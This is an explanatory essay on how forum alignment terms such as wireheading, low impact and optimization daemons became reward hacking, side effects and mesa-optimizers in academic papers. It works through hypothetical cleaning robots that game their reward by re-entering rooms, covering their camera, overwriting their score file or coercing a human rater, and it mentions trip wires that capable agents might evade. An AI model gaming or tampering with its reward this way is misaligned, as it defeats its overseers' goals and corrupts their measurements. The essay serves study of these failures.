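# How alignment ideas from internet forums were renamed in academic papers

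## What was renamed, and how can one tell whether an idea changed?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Much of its early vocabulary came not from journals but from the internet, where from about 2000 a loose group of programmers, philosophers and amateurs coined or borrowed names for the ways a very capable AI might go wrong. When machine-learning researchers took up the same worries in larger numbers, from 2016 on, they often used other names. Four ideas were renamed in this way: an AI that interferes with its own reward, an AI that alters more of the world than its task requires, a measure that stops tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimizes for it, and a trained system that turns out to have aims of its own.

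The discussion moved between several online venues. SL4 was a mailing list of the 2000s about superhuman AI. One of its most prolific writers was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog that took over much of the conversation. He also explained alignment concepts on Arbital, a wiki, in the mid-2010s. The Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for researchers, opened in 2018. Some of the discussion also took place on personal blogs. None of these venues refereed posts, though people disagreed quickly and sometimes sharply. In June 2006, for example, Bill Hibbard sent SL4 a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky about two draft papers, one of them on AI and existential risk. He wrote that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem with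 supervised learning and reinforcement, and copied the message to three other lists.

### Reward function, proxy, optimizer

Suppose someone wants a robot to keep a kitchen clean. Writing out every movement in advance is impractical, so the designer lets the robot learn by trial and error and gives it points according to how much cleaning fluid it uses. The rule that assigns the points is the reward function. The amount of fluid is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about, which is a clean kitchen. An optimizer is any process that searches among options for those that score highly. Here it is the training procedure, which tries out behaviours and strengthens the ones that earn points. The robot learns to pour fluid down the sink, because this earns points without cleaning the kitchen.

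The example of a cleaning robot rewarded for the fluid it uses comes from The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), and small changes to it illustrate all four ideas. If the robot jams the fluid meter so that it reads high while the bottle is still full, that is wireheading. If it mops well but knocks crockery off the table on its way, the breakage is a side effect, which a "low-impact" robot would avoid. If fluid use tracked cleanliness well enough until the robot started trying to increase it, that is Goodhart's law. Finally, training might happen to produce a program that itself plans towards a goal, one that earned points in the training kitchen but may differ from the designer's goal elsewhere. Forum writers called this second optimizer, inside the robot, a daemon to distinguish it from the one that trained the robot.

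### The four lineages

The earliest of the forum texts, Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), describes how one might design an AI that stays benevolent and lists wireheading among the ways the design could fail. Yudkowsky announced a draft on 18 April 2001 in a mailing-list message headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and the message's table of contents already had two sections named "Wireheading". Someone may have applied the word to AI before then. Yudkowsky had put a partial version of the text online in January.

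Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was writing about "reduced impact" AI on LessWrong by about 2012. The history of "optimization daemons" is less clear. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on mesa-optimization, Wei Dai raised a similar idea in 2003, in an SL4 thread called "'friendly' humans?", and Yudkowsky's Arbital page "Optimization daemons" followed, probably in 2016. If those dates are right, the idea existed for about thirteen years before it got the name that academics later replaced.

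Three papers brought most of these ideas from the forums into academic writing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, lists research problems for people who train machine-learning systems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by Manheim and Garrabrant, develops an earlier discussion by Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, into something closer to a formal classification. Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in 2019.

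| Old name | Earliest use traced | New name | Paper that carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Of people: Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy", 1969. Of AI: Yudkowsky, April 2001 | Reward hacking; later also reward tampering | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 |
| Low impact, reduced impact | Armstrong on LessWrong, about 2012 | Avoiding side effects | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 |
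| Goodhart's law and its four variants | The law: Charles Goodhart, 1975. The variants: Garrabrant on LessWrong, 2017 | Overoptimization; for many cases, specification gaming | Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018 |
| Optimization daemon, inner optimizer | The idea: Wei Dai on SL4, 2003. The name: Yudkowsky on Arbital, probably 2016 | Mesa-optimizer | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 |

The Goodhart row fits the scheme worst. Manheim and Garrabrant use "overoptimization" in their opening sentence but keep Goodhart's name in the title and in all their categories.

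### Names that came from elsewhere

Forum writers had borrowed two of the four old names in the table, so the table doesn't show that they invented all four ideas and academics relabelled them.

The idea of wireheading goes back to 1953, when the psychologist James Olds implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let them switch on the current with a lever. He and Peter Milner reported the next year that the rats pulled it 1,920 times an hour. Niven imagined people doing the same to themselves and coined the word "wirehead" for them, and Spider Robinson built his 1982 novel *Mindkiller* on the theme. Yudkowsky credits both novelists in his glossary, which also gives a precedent from university AI research. In Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, part of the system "cheated" by assigning itself a high value. Yudkowsky recalled that another stock example on the forums, an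 AI that turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, came to him from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of academic AI.

Goodhart's law is older than any of the forums. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, if a central bank starts basing policy on a measure of money because it moves with inflation, the two may stop moving together. Manheim and Garrabrant add that Donald Campbell's similar law about social statistics arguably has the better claim to priority. They also concede that their categories do not match what any of these people originally discussed, because nobody had formally defined the terms.

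Academics were writing about wireheading before 2016. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau presented a paper at a small conference on artificial general intelligence in which a learning agent can use a "delusion box" to raise the reward it observes. They showed that reinforcement-learning agents will use it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, called the box a precise analogy to the rats' lever, since in both cases the agent's action raises its own reward. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed wireheading in machines in a journal paper accepted in June 2013, and he presented the term as a familiar one from neuroscience.

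The word "wireheading" is also still in use, despite its supposed replacement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as an agent manipulating its "reward measurement apparatus", and tests language models for it. Forum writers also changed their own terms. They used both "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon" on LessWrong before "mesa-optimizer" replaced them there too.

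### What to compare

Whether an idea changed along with its name is a separate matter from who coined what, and four comparisons help to settle it.

One way to tell whether an idea changed is to check which cases the word covers. The Next Web's article calls the robot at the sink a case of wireheading. This is doubtful under the definition in Yudkowsky's glossary, where a wirehead AI is one that has replaced its goal with the indicator of success. The robot never had the goal of a clean kitchen, only a goal involving the fluid. People who agree about clear cases often disagree about one like this, so borderline cases reveal more about a definition than clear ones do.

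A term can also imply a mechanism. Suppose a kitchen robot is rewarded according to a meter that measures how much fluid it uses. The meter may read high because the robot poured a lot of fluid through it or because the robot broke it. The fix in the first case is a better proxy, and in the second it is a meter the robot can't reach. An engineer who hears a term that covers both cases learns that something went wrong with the reward, but not what to fix.

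Writers may also have different kinds of AI in mind. In 2001, Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine that can examine and rewrite its own goal system, and one of his arguments depends on this ability. If such a machine imagined a future in which its pleasure counter ran wild, it would judge that future by its current goals and see a malfunction to avoid. In 2016, two researchers trained an AI to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found that it could skid in an endless circle collecting items, and so never finished the race. Nothing in the account of that program suggests that it had a model of its own goals to consult. Yudkowsky's argument may be right about his machine, but it gives no reassurance about the boat-racing program, even if a writer uses the same word for both.

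The last comparison is of arguments and citations. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* cites Olds and Milner for the origin of the term, along with theoretical works going back to Yudkowsky's 2001 text. A reader who follows those references arrives at the forum discussion. Papers that use a newer name more often cite whoever introduced it, so a reader may have no reason to look further back. Citations are imperfect evidence, however, because later papers can keep citing a work without using its argument, or use an argument picked up in conversation without citing anyone.

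### Carnap on replacing a concept

These comparisons can show that an idea changed, but not whether it changed for the better. A standard from outside AI helps with that judgment. The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap spent much of his career replacing vague concepts with sharper ones, a procedure he called explication from 1945 on. De Benedetto (2023) quotes the definition from Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), in which a new exact concept, the explicatum, replaces an "inexact, prescientific concept", the explicandum. Carnap advised first using examples and informal explanation to pin down which uses of the old concept matter.

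The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, describes what he looked for in a new concept that replaces an old one. It should be similar to the old concept, keeping many of the uses that mattered. It should be more exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state general laws or to connect their subject to theories they already trust. Simplicity decides only between candidates that do equally well on the other three. Carnap did not mean these as strict conditions.

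Carnap's similarity requirement is looser than one might think. He accepted that biologists stopped counting whales as fish, as everyday speech once did, because the narrower class was more useful for research. He illustrated increasing exactness with the move from "warm" to "warmer than" to "has a temperature of 25 degrees". He did not expect every concept to become numerical, and thought that for some psychological concepts a good comparison might be the most one could have.

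Carnap's own treatment of confirmation shows why explication can be useful. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they can mean that H is now probable, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. They can also mean that E has made H more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose a test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.10. The test confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but not the first, because the patient still probably does not have the disease. Carl Hempel had found that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap attributed this absurd result to the double meaning, since some of Hempel's principles concern high probability and others concern a rise in probability. So when later writers divide a word such as "wireheading"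 among several narrower terms, the division alone is not evidence that something was lost, and it may clear up a confusion.

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a vague concept with an exact one, as Carnap proposed, does not solve a philosophical problem and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems come from loose language, and that a problem that vanishes when the language improves was never real. This dispute matters for the renamed AI terms. A researcher who counts the objects an agent knocks over in a small simulated room has an exact concept, and a fruitful one if other researchers can build on the count. Strawson would ask whether it still captures the worry about a machine that dismantles the solar system. Carnap's answer works where the older problem came from careless wording, but the wish that a powerful machine should leave the rest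 of the world alone does not seem to be that kind of problem.

Carnap's scheme also assumes a fairly settled starting concept, which the forums did not always have. The LessWrong wiki entry *Wireheading*, as copied on the alternative site GreaterWrong, defines the word as artificial stimulation of the brain for pleasure and, in an expanded sense, as any way of maximizing a good feeling that "fails to realize what we value". This is quite different from Yudkowsky's indicator that usurps a goal, and neither definition mentions a reward function. Whether a later paper narrowed the term therefore depends on which earlier definition it is compared with.

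### Jingle and jangle

In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace the jingle fallacy to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the jangle fallacy to Truman Kelley in 1927.

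Two widely used reading tests are an example of a jingle. Both are called tests of "reading comprehension", and a psychologist might use either one to measure it. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two earlier eye-movement studies in which average-to-skilled readers' scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 would be none. The tests seem to draw on different skills. Kelley's own example of a jangle was "intelligence" and "achievement". *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives a more recent one, "grit" and "conscientiousness", two labels from personality research that can be applied to what is really the same measure.

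Both errors are possible with the AI terms. The Next Web's article calls the robot at the sink a wireheader and gives "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as other names for the same glitch. If so, the three terms jangle, and a researcher who searches for only one will miss work that uses the other two. If the terms instead cover different cases or mechanisms, treating them as synonyms loses a distinction that somebody may need when choosing a remedy. Hanfstingl and colleagues report that psychology still has no effective way to prevent either fallacy after more than a century. They propose ignoring the labels and comparing how each study was set up with what it found. Studies with the same specifications and different results would suggest a jingle, while studies with different specifications and suspiciously similar results would suggest a jangle. For "wireheading" and "reward hacking",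 the nearest equivalent is to apply both definitions to the same concrete cases and see where the answers differ.

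## Why did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" choose other words?

Two of the four ideas, wireheading and low impact, got their academic names from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), which listed "avoiding reward hacking" and "avoiding negative side effects" among five research problems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Their co-authors were John Schulman of OpenAI, then a new lab, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley.

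### Accidents and the cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues called their subject "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other implementation errors. The definition excludes misuse, such as a criminal training a program to break into websites, but includes catastrophes. If an AI turned the solar system into computing hardware, as in a scenario from the forums, that would count as an accident, because nobody intended the result and a badly chosen objective caused it. The paper deals with smaller harms only because of its examples.

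Most of those examples involve a fictional office-cleaning robot. One, in which the robot pours bleach down the drain, closely resembles the example of the kitchen robot at the sink. Amodei and colleagues sorted their five problems by where in the design something had gone wrong.

Sometimes the objective itself is wrong. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because its objective doesn't include keeping the vase intact. The paper calls this kind of damage a side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes, which is reward hacking. In other cases the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask everyone in the building about every object it finds. The paper calls this problem "scalable oversight". One suggested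 remedy is to show the robot its true reward on only a fraction of its attempts, so that it has to learn which easily observed signs, such as visible dirt, predict how a careful human would judge the result. As a first test, Amodei and colleagues proposed teaching a program to balance a pole while showing it the reward in a random 10% of episodes, to see whether it learned nearly as fast as usual.

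A system with a correct objective can still cause harm while it is learning, or after it leaves the setting it learned in. A robot that tries out mopping strategies should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet ("safe exploration"). A robot trained on factory floors may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office ("robustness to distributional shift").

Machine-learning researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration and distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, and they described their aim on those two problems as exploratory. The problems that had been discussed on the forums were therefore among the least established in the field, and Amodei and colleagues listed them alongside subjects that machine-learning readers already took seriously.

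### Why they left out superintelligence

Much public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned extreme scenarios, especially a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites *Superintelligence* (2014) for these scenarios, a book by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to needless speculation that lacks precision. On this point they cited the computer scientist Ernest Davis's "Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence", published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015, and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's 2016 discussion of Bostrom's book. They did not argue that the extreme scenarios were impossible, and they expected the problems they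 described to become more important as AI improved.

In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called most previous discussion of AI safety risks "very hypothetical and speculative" and said it was essential to ground the concerns in real machine-learning research.

Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in the AI community had reacted poorly to the focus on superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who had called superintelligence at worst "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Earlier in June, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong had released *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a technical paper on how to interrupt a learning system, and *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (2016) described the news coverage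 of it as "often hyperbolic". Anyone publishing from Google that month had reason to avoid the older language and use examples like a robot knocking over a vase, though Amodei and colleagues gave precision as their reason, not bad publicity.

Amodei, who had by then moved to OpenAI, explained himself at more length in an August 2016 interview that Ariel Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. He had also found a scattered machine-learning literature, much of it tied to particular applications and older than the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted a "middle space" between the two, where people could think in a principled way about systems that existed or would exist within a few years.

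He called his difference with the long-term-risk community "more tactical". It was about what he called the empirical feedback loop, which requires a system that already exists. A researcher guesses that the system has some problem, tests it, finds one part of the problem but not another, and revises the guess.

All of this explains the choice of scenarios better than the choice of words. A researcher can study wireheading in a small simulation without mentioning superintelligence, and the paper recommends building more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. In the interview, Amodei mentioned neither "wireheading" nor "low impact". The paper comes closest to giving a reason for a new word when it introduces reward hacking as "a generalization of the wireheading problem". If the new idea is wider, the old name would be misleading, and Amodei and colleagues kept "wireheading"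 for the narrower case of an agent that tampers with the machinery computing its reward. They gave no comparable reason for "side effects", though they credited Armstrong with informally discussing a version of the problem under the heading of "low impact agents".

### The renamers as insiders

In its section on related efforts, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists several communities that had thought about AI safety, among them a "Futurist Community" of academics and nonprofits that includes the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that MIRI had studied some of the same issues, such as wireheading, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and contrasted this with their own empirical focus. A reader could easily conclude that two separate groups had arrived at similar worries and that the scientists had then refined the futurists' version.

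Christiano, one of the paper's authors, had helped with a LessWrong post that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites and describes as informal. In that 2012 post, Armstrong asked readers for help with the mathematics of reduced impact and opened by thanking Christiano. Christiano also wrote a long series of blog essays under the title "AI Control". The Arbital wiki listed about forty of them on a page called *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which notes that the Future of Life Institute funded the work. According to a footnote in the 2016 paper, its discussion of learning from occasional rewards "draws heavily" on one of his essays. The paper's section on related efforts credits informal writing by Christiano and Steinhardt, another of its authors, with inspiring other parts.

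The acknowledgements are further evidence of this. Amodei and colleagues thanked Orseau, the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on risks from advanced AI. Christiano and Steinhardt, at least, already knew the older arguments and changed their vocabulary because they were now addressing people who mostly didn't know them.

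### Wording in transition

Steinhardt's earlier vocabulary appears in an essay he wrote as a doctoral student a year before the paper. *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (Steinhardt, 2015) addressed other AI researchers and divided the subject into "ordinary engineering" and "extraordinary engineering". Ordinary engineering covered familiar faults of machine-learning models, such as fragility. For example, the accuracy of one program for recognizing names in text fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked much the same. Extraordinary engineering covered risks that could affect a large fraction of the world's population, including "mis-optimization", in which a highly capable AI gains a great deal of power, pursues too narrow a goal and harms people in the process. Steinhardt noted that Bostrom had already elaborated this problem with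 the example of an AI that makes paperclips, and that Yudkowsky had argued an AI could easily acquire power from few initial resources. Steinhardt rejected the strongest form of Bostrom's thesis that beliefs and values are independent, but thought his own argument often led to similar conclusions.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dropped the division between fragile models and overly narrow goals. It put both in one list, with the fragile model as "distributional shift" and the narrow goal as "side effects" and "reward hacking," and illustrated every item with the same robot. This made the narrow goal look like an engineering problem, presumably on purpose. The paper also left out Steinhardt's own requirement that a risk be globally catastrophic to justify extraordinary precautions.

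Christiano's essays use both vocabularies. In *Reward engineering*, he hoped to avoid "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for an AI that achieves a stated goal in a way its makers would reject. A few lines earlier, he described an objective that designers know but find "too expensive to frequently evaluate". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines scalable oversight in almost the same words but never uses "perverse instantiation".

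Neither Steinhardt's essay nor *Reward engineering* contains the phrase "reward hacking". Researchers have since cited a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, a theorist of universal AI, for the idea, but that doesn't show that Hutter used the phrase. Amodei and colleagues put it in quotation marks when they first defined it and credited it to no one. They may have coined it or written down a phrase that people in their labs already used.

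### How people received it

People who had worried about advanced AI for years mostly welcomed the paper. MIRI, whose work the paper had described as more philosophical, called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" in its newsletter that summer. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was "very excited" and recommended it to anyone wondering whether research could reduce the risks from advanced AI. He also disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy.

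Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute commented in detail on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" before it was published. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called the paper a milestone and put some of its terms back into the forums' vocabulary. She wrote "reward hacking (also known as wireheading)" and described the challenge as specifying what it means for an agent to have a "low impact" on its environment. Amodei and colleagues had presented reward hacking as wider than wireheading, but Krakovna used the terms as synonyms the same week the paper came out.

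The LessWrong thread *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* is short, and nobody in it complains about the new names. One commenter liked that the robot failures were "not like from the Terminator movie", because people might then discuss them more seriously. The next few comments returned to whether anyone could confine a superintelligence.

Outside that circle, the plain examples seem to have worked as intended. Amodei said in Conn's interview that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought people like Etzioni had been skeptical mostly because the problem was vague and nobody could see how to work on it, whereas a researcher could now write a paper on it. He added that a number of people had approached him at OpenAI wanting to work on these topics. This is one author's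 account of his own paper's success, but Etzioni, at least, had no reason to flatter the forums.

The case for the new words also depends on the claim that they describe the same problems as the old ones. Amodei argued that if an AI more powerful than humans had the paper's problems, the result would be the kind of scenario Bostrom described. On this view, the robot with its eyes closed is a small instance of the same failure, so researchers can learn about the large one from experiments on the robot. The experiments may also show that parts of the older arguments are wrong, which forum discussion could not do.

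Those who feared dilution doubted that small problems in current systems were close enough to the large ones they stood for. MIRI's choice of work shows this worry more clearly than reviews of the paper do. In the same year, MIRI started its own machine-learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced ML Systems", and *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on that agenda, is organized around problems with "highly capable AI systems". The agenda required solutions to keep working on systems far more capable than existing ones, so a solution could not rely on a system's failure to discover some fact or strategy. For example, a camera in the supply cupboard would stop today's cleaning robot from hiding rubbish there, but not a robot that understood the camera. The camera would work in an experiment with today's robot, and a researcher who knew only the 2016 vocabulary might not see why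 anyone was still worried.

Steinhardt had made the best argument for this side a year earlier. He wrote that an AI's capabilities might change so rapidly that the usual process of trial and error, which is what Amodei's feedback loop consists of, would no longer be available. He also pointed out that an AI with false beliefs may notice that its predictions fail, while an AI that had learned the wrong values might never encounter anything that corrects them. If he was right, experiments on weak systems are still worth doing, but they can't show whether a method will work on strong ones.

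The 2016 paper contains traces of this reasoning. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting deliberate weaknesses as "trip wires" to catch an agent that hacks its reward, and warned that a sufficiently capable agent might see through them. They also wrote that once an agent finds an easy way to get high reward, it won't be inclined to stop. But these are single sentences among pages of proposals, and someone looking for an experiment to run could overlook them.

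The authors kept changing their terms. In November 2016, Christiano (2016) discussed the field's competing names in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*. A bibliography lists that post under the blog title "AI Alignment", whereas the June paper had cited his blog as "AI Control". Steinhardt and Schulman later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which grouped research problems under four headings. "Side effects" and "reward hacking" were no longer headings, but "Alignment" was, a word MIRI researchers had used in the title of their 2014 agenda on superintelligence.

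In his talk *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) used the term "intent alignment", which he thought Christiano had coined, for getting a system to conform to its designers' goals. He said he wanted to connect failures seen in current systems with those that people discuss for future ones. Amodei had hoped in 2016 that experiments would make that connection, and seven years later Steinhardt, one of his co-authors, still saw a need to argue for it.

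## Is reward hacking the same thing as wireheading?

They are not the same by the 2016 definition, in which Amodei and colleagues made wireheading one kind of reward hacking, so an agent can hack its reward without wireheading. That definition doesn't fully settle the question, because people had earlier used "wireheading" for rather different problems, some of which the 2016 paper put under another heading.

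### What wireheading meant before 2016

Later writers drew on experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. A signal in the rat's brain normally rises when it gets something it needs, such as food, and the electrode raised the signal without the food. The experiments suggest two worries about AI. A machine might come to want the signal instead of the thing it stands for, or it might have wanted only the signal from the start and find a quick way to raise it.

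Yudkowsky had the former worry in mind, which the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* calls the "wirehead problem". The glossary separates it from the "wirehead fallacy", the idea that every sufficiently intelligent mind must value pleasure above all else. He was answering people who thought an AI would come to value whichever piece of code registers success more than success itself. He replied that if indicators always replaced what they indicate, the replacement would never end. A mind that cared only about a counter of its successes would come to care only about its belief that the counter was high, then only about an indicator of that belief, and so on.

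This reply is less convincing for a machine that learns from rewards. Training acts on a signal at one place in the hardware, as the electrode did in the rat. It reinforces whatever raises the signal there, and nothing pushes the system on to the next indicator. Yudkowsky's better argument, that an AI would see a runaway counter as a malfunction, works only for a machine that can foresee that future.

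Yudkowsky thought the wirehead problem could happen because it had happened in Eurisko. Douglas Lenat's program wrote its own rules of thumb and scored each one's worth, up to 999. One new rule quickly rose almost to the top. Lenat's team found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could rewrite any safeguard, so Lenat put a small part of the program where they could not change it. Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system would work for an early AI but not for one that keeps improving itself, which would eventually have good reasons to alter its goal system. Until the AI could predict the results, he wanted it to refuse any change that mentioned the goal system directly.

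Ring and Orseau's 2011 delusion box lets an agent alter what it observes. The kind of agent they studied wants high observed reward from the start, so it can use the box without any change of goals. In "Learning What to Value", published the same year, Daniel Dewey argued more broadly that people never actually want a machine to maximize reward, so a very capable reward-maximizer would often work against them. He proposed that the agent should instead be unsure which outcomes are valuable and learn this from evidence.

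Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, combined these two lines of thought a month before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. They used "wireheading" to mean an agent shortcutting its reward sensor to get the maximum reading. In their alternative, the agent treats each reward as evidence about what it should value, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to interfere with that evidence. A cleaning robot of this kind would take a point for a clean room as evidence that people like clean rooms, but it would learn nothing about what people like from a point it had awarded itself.

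### Six ways to hack a reward

Amodei and colleagues introduced reward hacking with an agent that finds a programming error in its reward function and uses it to collect an enormous score. The agent treats the error as a feature of its world, and so as good a way as any to earn reward. This description of the agent's point of view follows Ring and Orseau and leaves out Yudkowsky's worry, that a mind might exchange one goal for another. Their paper then lists six ways reward hacking can arise. It illustrates two with the cleaning robot and the others mostly with games and advertising, but the robot could illustrate all six.

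An office-cleaning robot can observe only what its camera shows, so it can earn reward by closing its eyes. Amodei and colleagues called this source of reward hacking "partially observed goals". In theory, a designer can always write a reward in terms of the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but that reward often depends on long chains of past events and is too complicated to use.

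"Complicated systems" are a source of reward hacking because longer programs contain more bugs. In some versions of Super Mario, a player can run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A cleaning robot's room-counting software might have a similar bug that counts a room as cleaned when the robot reverses through a doorway three times.

"Abstract rewards" depend on a concept such as tidiness, which a designer can't define in a few lines. The designer may instead train a neural network on examples to judge it. Such networks sometimes respond erratically to unusual inputs, so the robot might find an odd arrangement of chairs and paper that the network rates as tidier than any clean room.

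Goodhart's law explains why the robot pours bleach down the drain, and a "feedback loop" is a special case of that law. The paper's example of a loop is a program that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still. Similarly, suppose an office has several robots, each robot earns a point whenever staff request it, and the booking screen lists the most requested robot first. A robot that happens to get a few extra requests in its first week will stay at the top, whether or not it cleans well. Its reward then no longer reflects what the designers wanted, even though the robot did nothing clever.

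The sixth source of reward hacking is "environmental embedding". Textbooks describe reward as coming from the environment, but in a real machine some sensor or set of transistors has to compute it. A robot that can act widely enough could tamper with that hardware to give itself any score. Amodei and colleagues noted that people often call this wireheading, and thought it a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid. It is especially worrying when a person gives the reward, because the robot then has an incentive to coerce that person.

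The boundary between "partially observed goals" and "environmental embedding" does not match earlier usage of "wireheading". Amodei and colleagues cited Ring and Orseau as an example of wireheading, but the delusion box distorts what an agent perceives, much as the robot does by closing its eyes, so it fits "partially observed goals" better. The 2016 paper therefore put wireheading inside a wider category and applied the word to fewer cases than before.

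Amodei and colleagues grouped such different things together because, they argued, bad rewards have general causes that researchers could study, and are not just isolated mistakes that designers could avoid by choosing the next reward more carefully. This is a good reason to study all six, but it doesn't show that they have a common remedy.

### A robot paid for clean rooms

A made-up example shows how the remedies differ. Suppose an office has 40 rooms, cleaning a room properly takes 40 minutes, and the robot works a 480-minute shift. It earns one point for every visit that ends with its camera showing no mess. If it cleans properly, it finishes 12 rooms and earns 12 points.

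The robot could also clean a single room and then keep driving out and back in. If each return takes two minutes, it can make 220 more visits in the remaining 440 minutes and finish with 221 points and one clean room. The camera and counter worked correctly, but the reward rule was faulty. The remedy is a better rule, such as one that rewards each room only once per shift. This is reward hacking in the 2016 sense, but people had little reason to call it wireheading.

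Under the new rule, the robot could spend ten minutes taping over its camera and then two minutes in each of the 40 rooms. After 90 minutes it would have 40 points and no clean rooms. Rewriting the rule again would not help much, because any rule would be applied to a false picture. The designers need better sensors. They could perhaps add a second camera on the ceiling and score the robot on the worse of the two readings.

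The robot could also open the file that holds its score. If the counter goes up to 65,535, the robot will write that number there without visiting any room. This bypasses both the rule and the cameras, so the designers have to isolate the reward process, for example by keeping the score on a computer that the robot can't reach. Isolation would not have stopped the robot that kept re-entering one room, because an isolated counter would have correctly recorded its 221 points.

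| What the robot does | Rooms cleaned | Points | Names that fit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans properly | 12 | 12 | None | None needed |
| Re-enters one clean room | 1 | 221 | Reward hacking | Better reward |
| Covers the camera | 0 | 40 | Reward hacking; also wireheading, if the delusion box is | Better sensors |
| Overwrites the score | 0 | 65,535 | Reward hacking and wireheading | Isolating the reward process |

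Amodei and colleagues suggested several other remedies, most of which are also specific to one or two sources. One is a cap on the total reward. Suppose that overwriting the score succeeds once in a hundred attempts and otherwise leaves the robot with nothing. Without a cap, an attempt is worth about 655 points on average (0.01 × 65,535), far more than the 12 from cleaning. With a cap of 40 points per shift, it is worth 0.4, so cleaning is the better choice. But a robot that tapes over its camera reliably gets its 40 points, so the cap does not deter it.

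### Reward corruption and reward tampering

"Reward hacking" was now a broad term, and researchers who wanted to prove something about the robot with access to its own score needed a narrower one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), whose lead author was Everitt, did not yet supply one. It noted that earlier work had mainly dealt with wireheading, and defined a wider "reward corruption problem", the problem of how to come close to optimizing the true reward when the reward data may be false for any reason.

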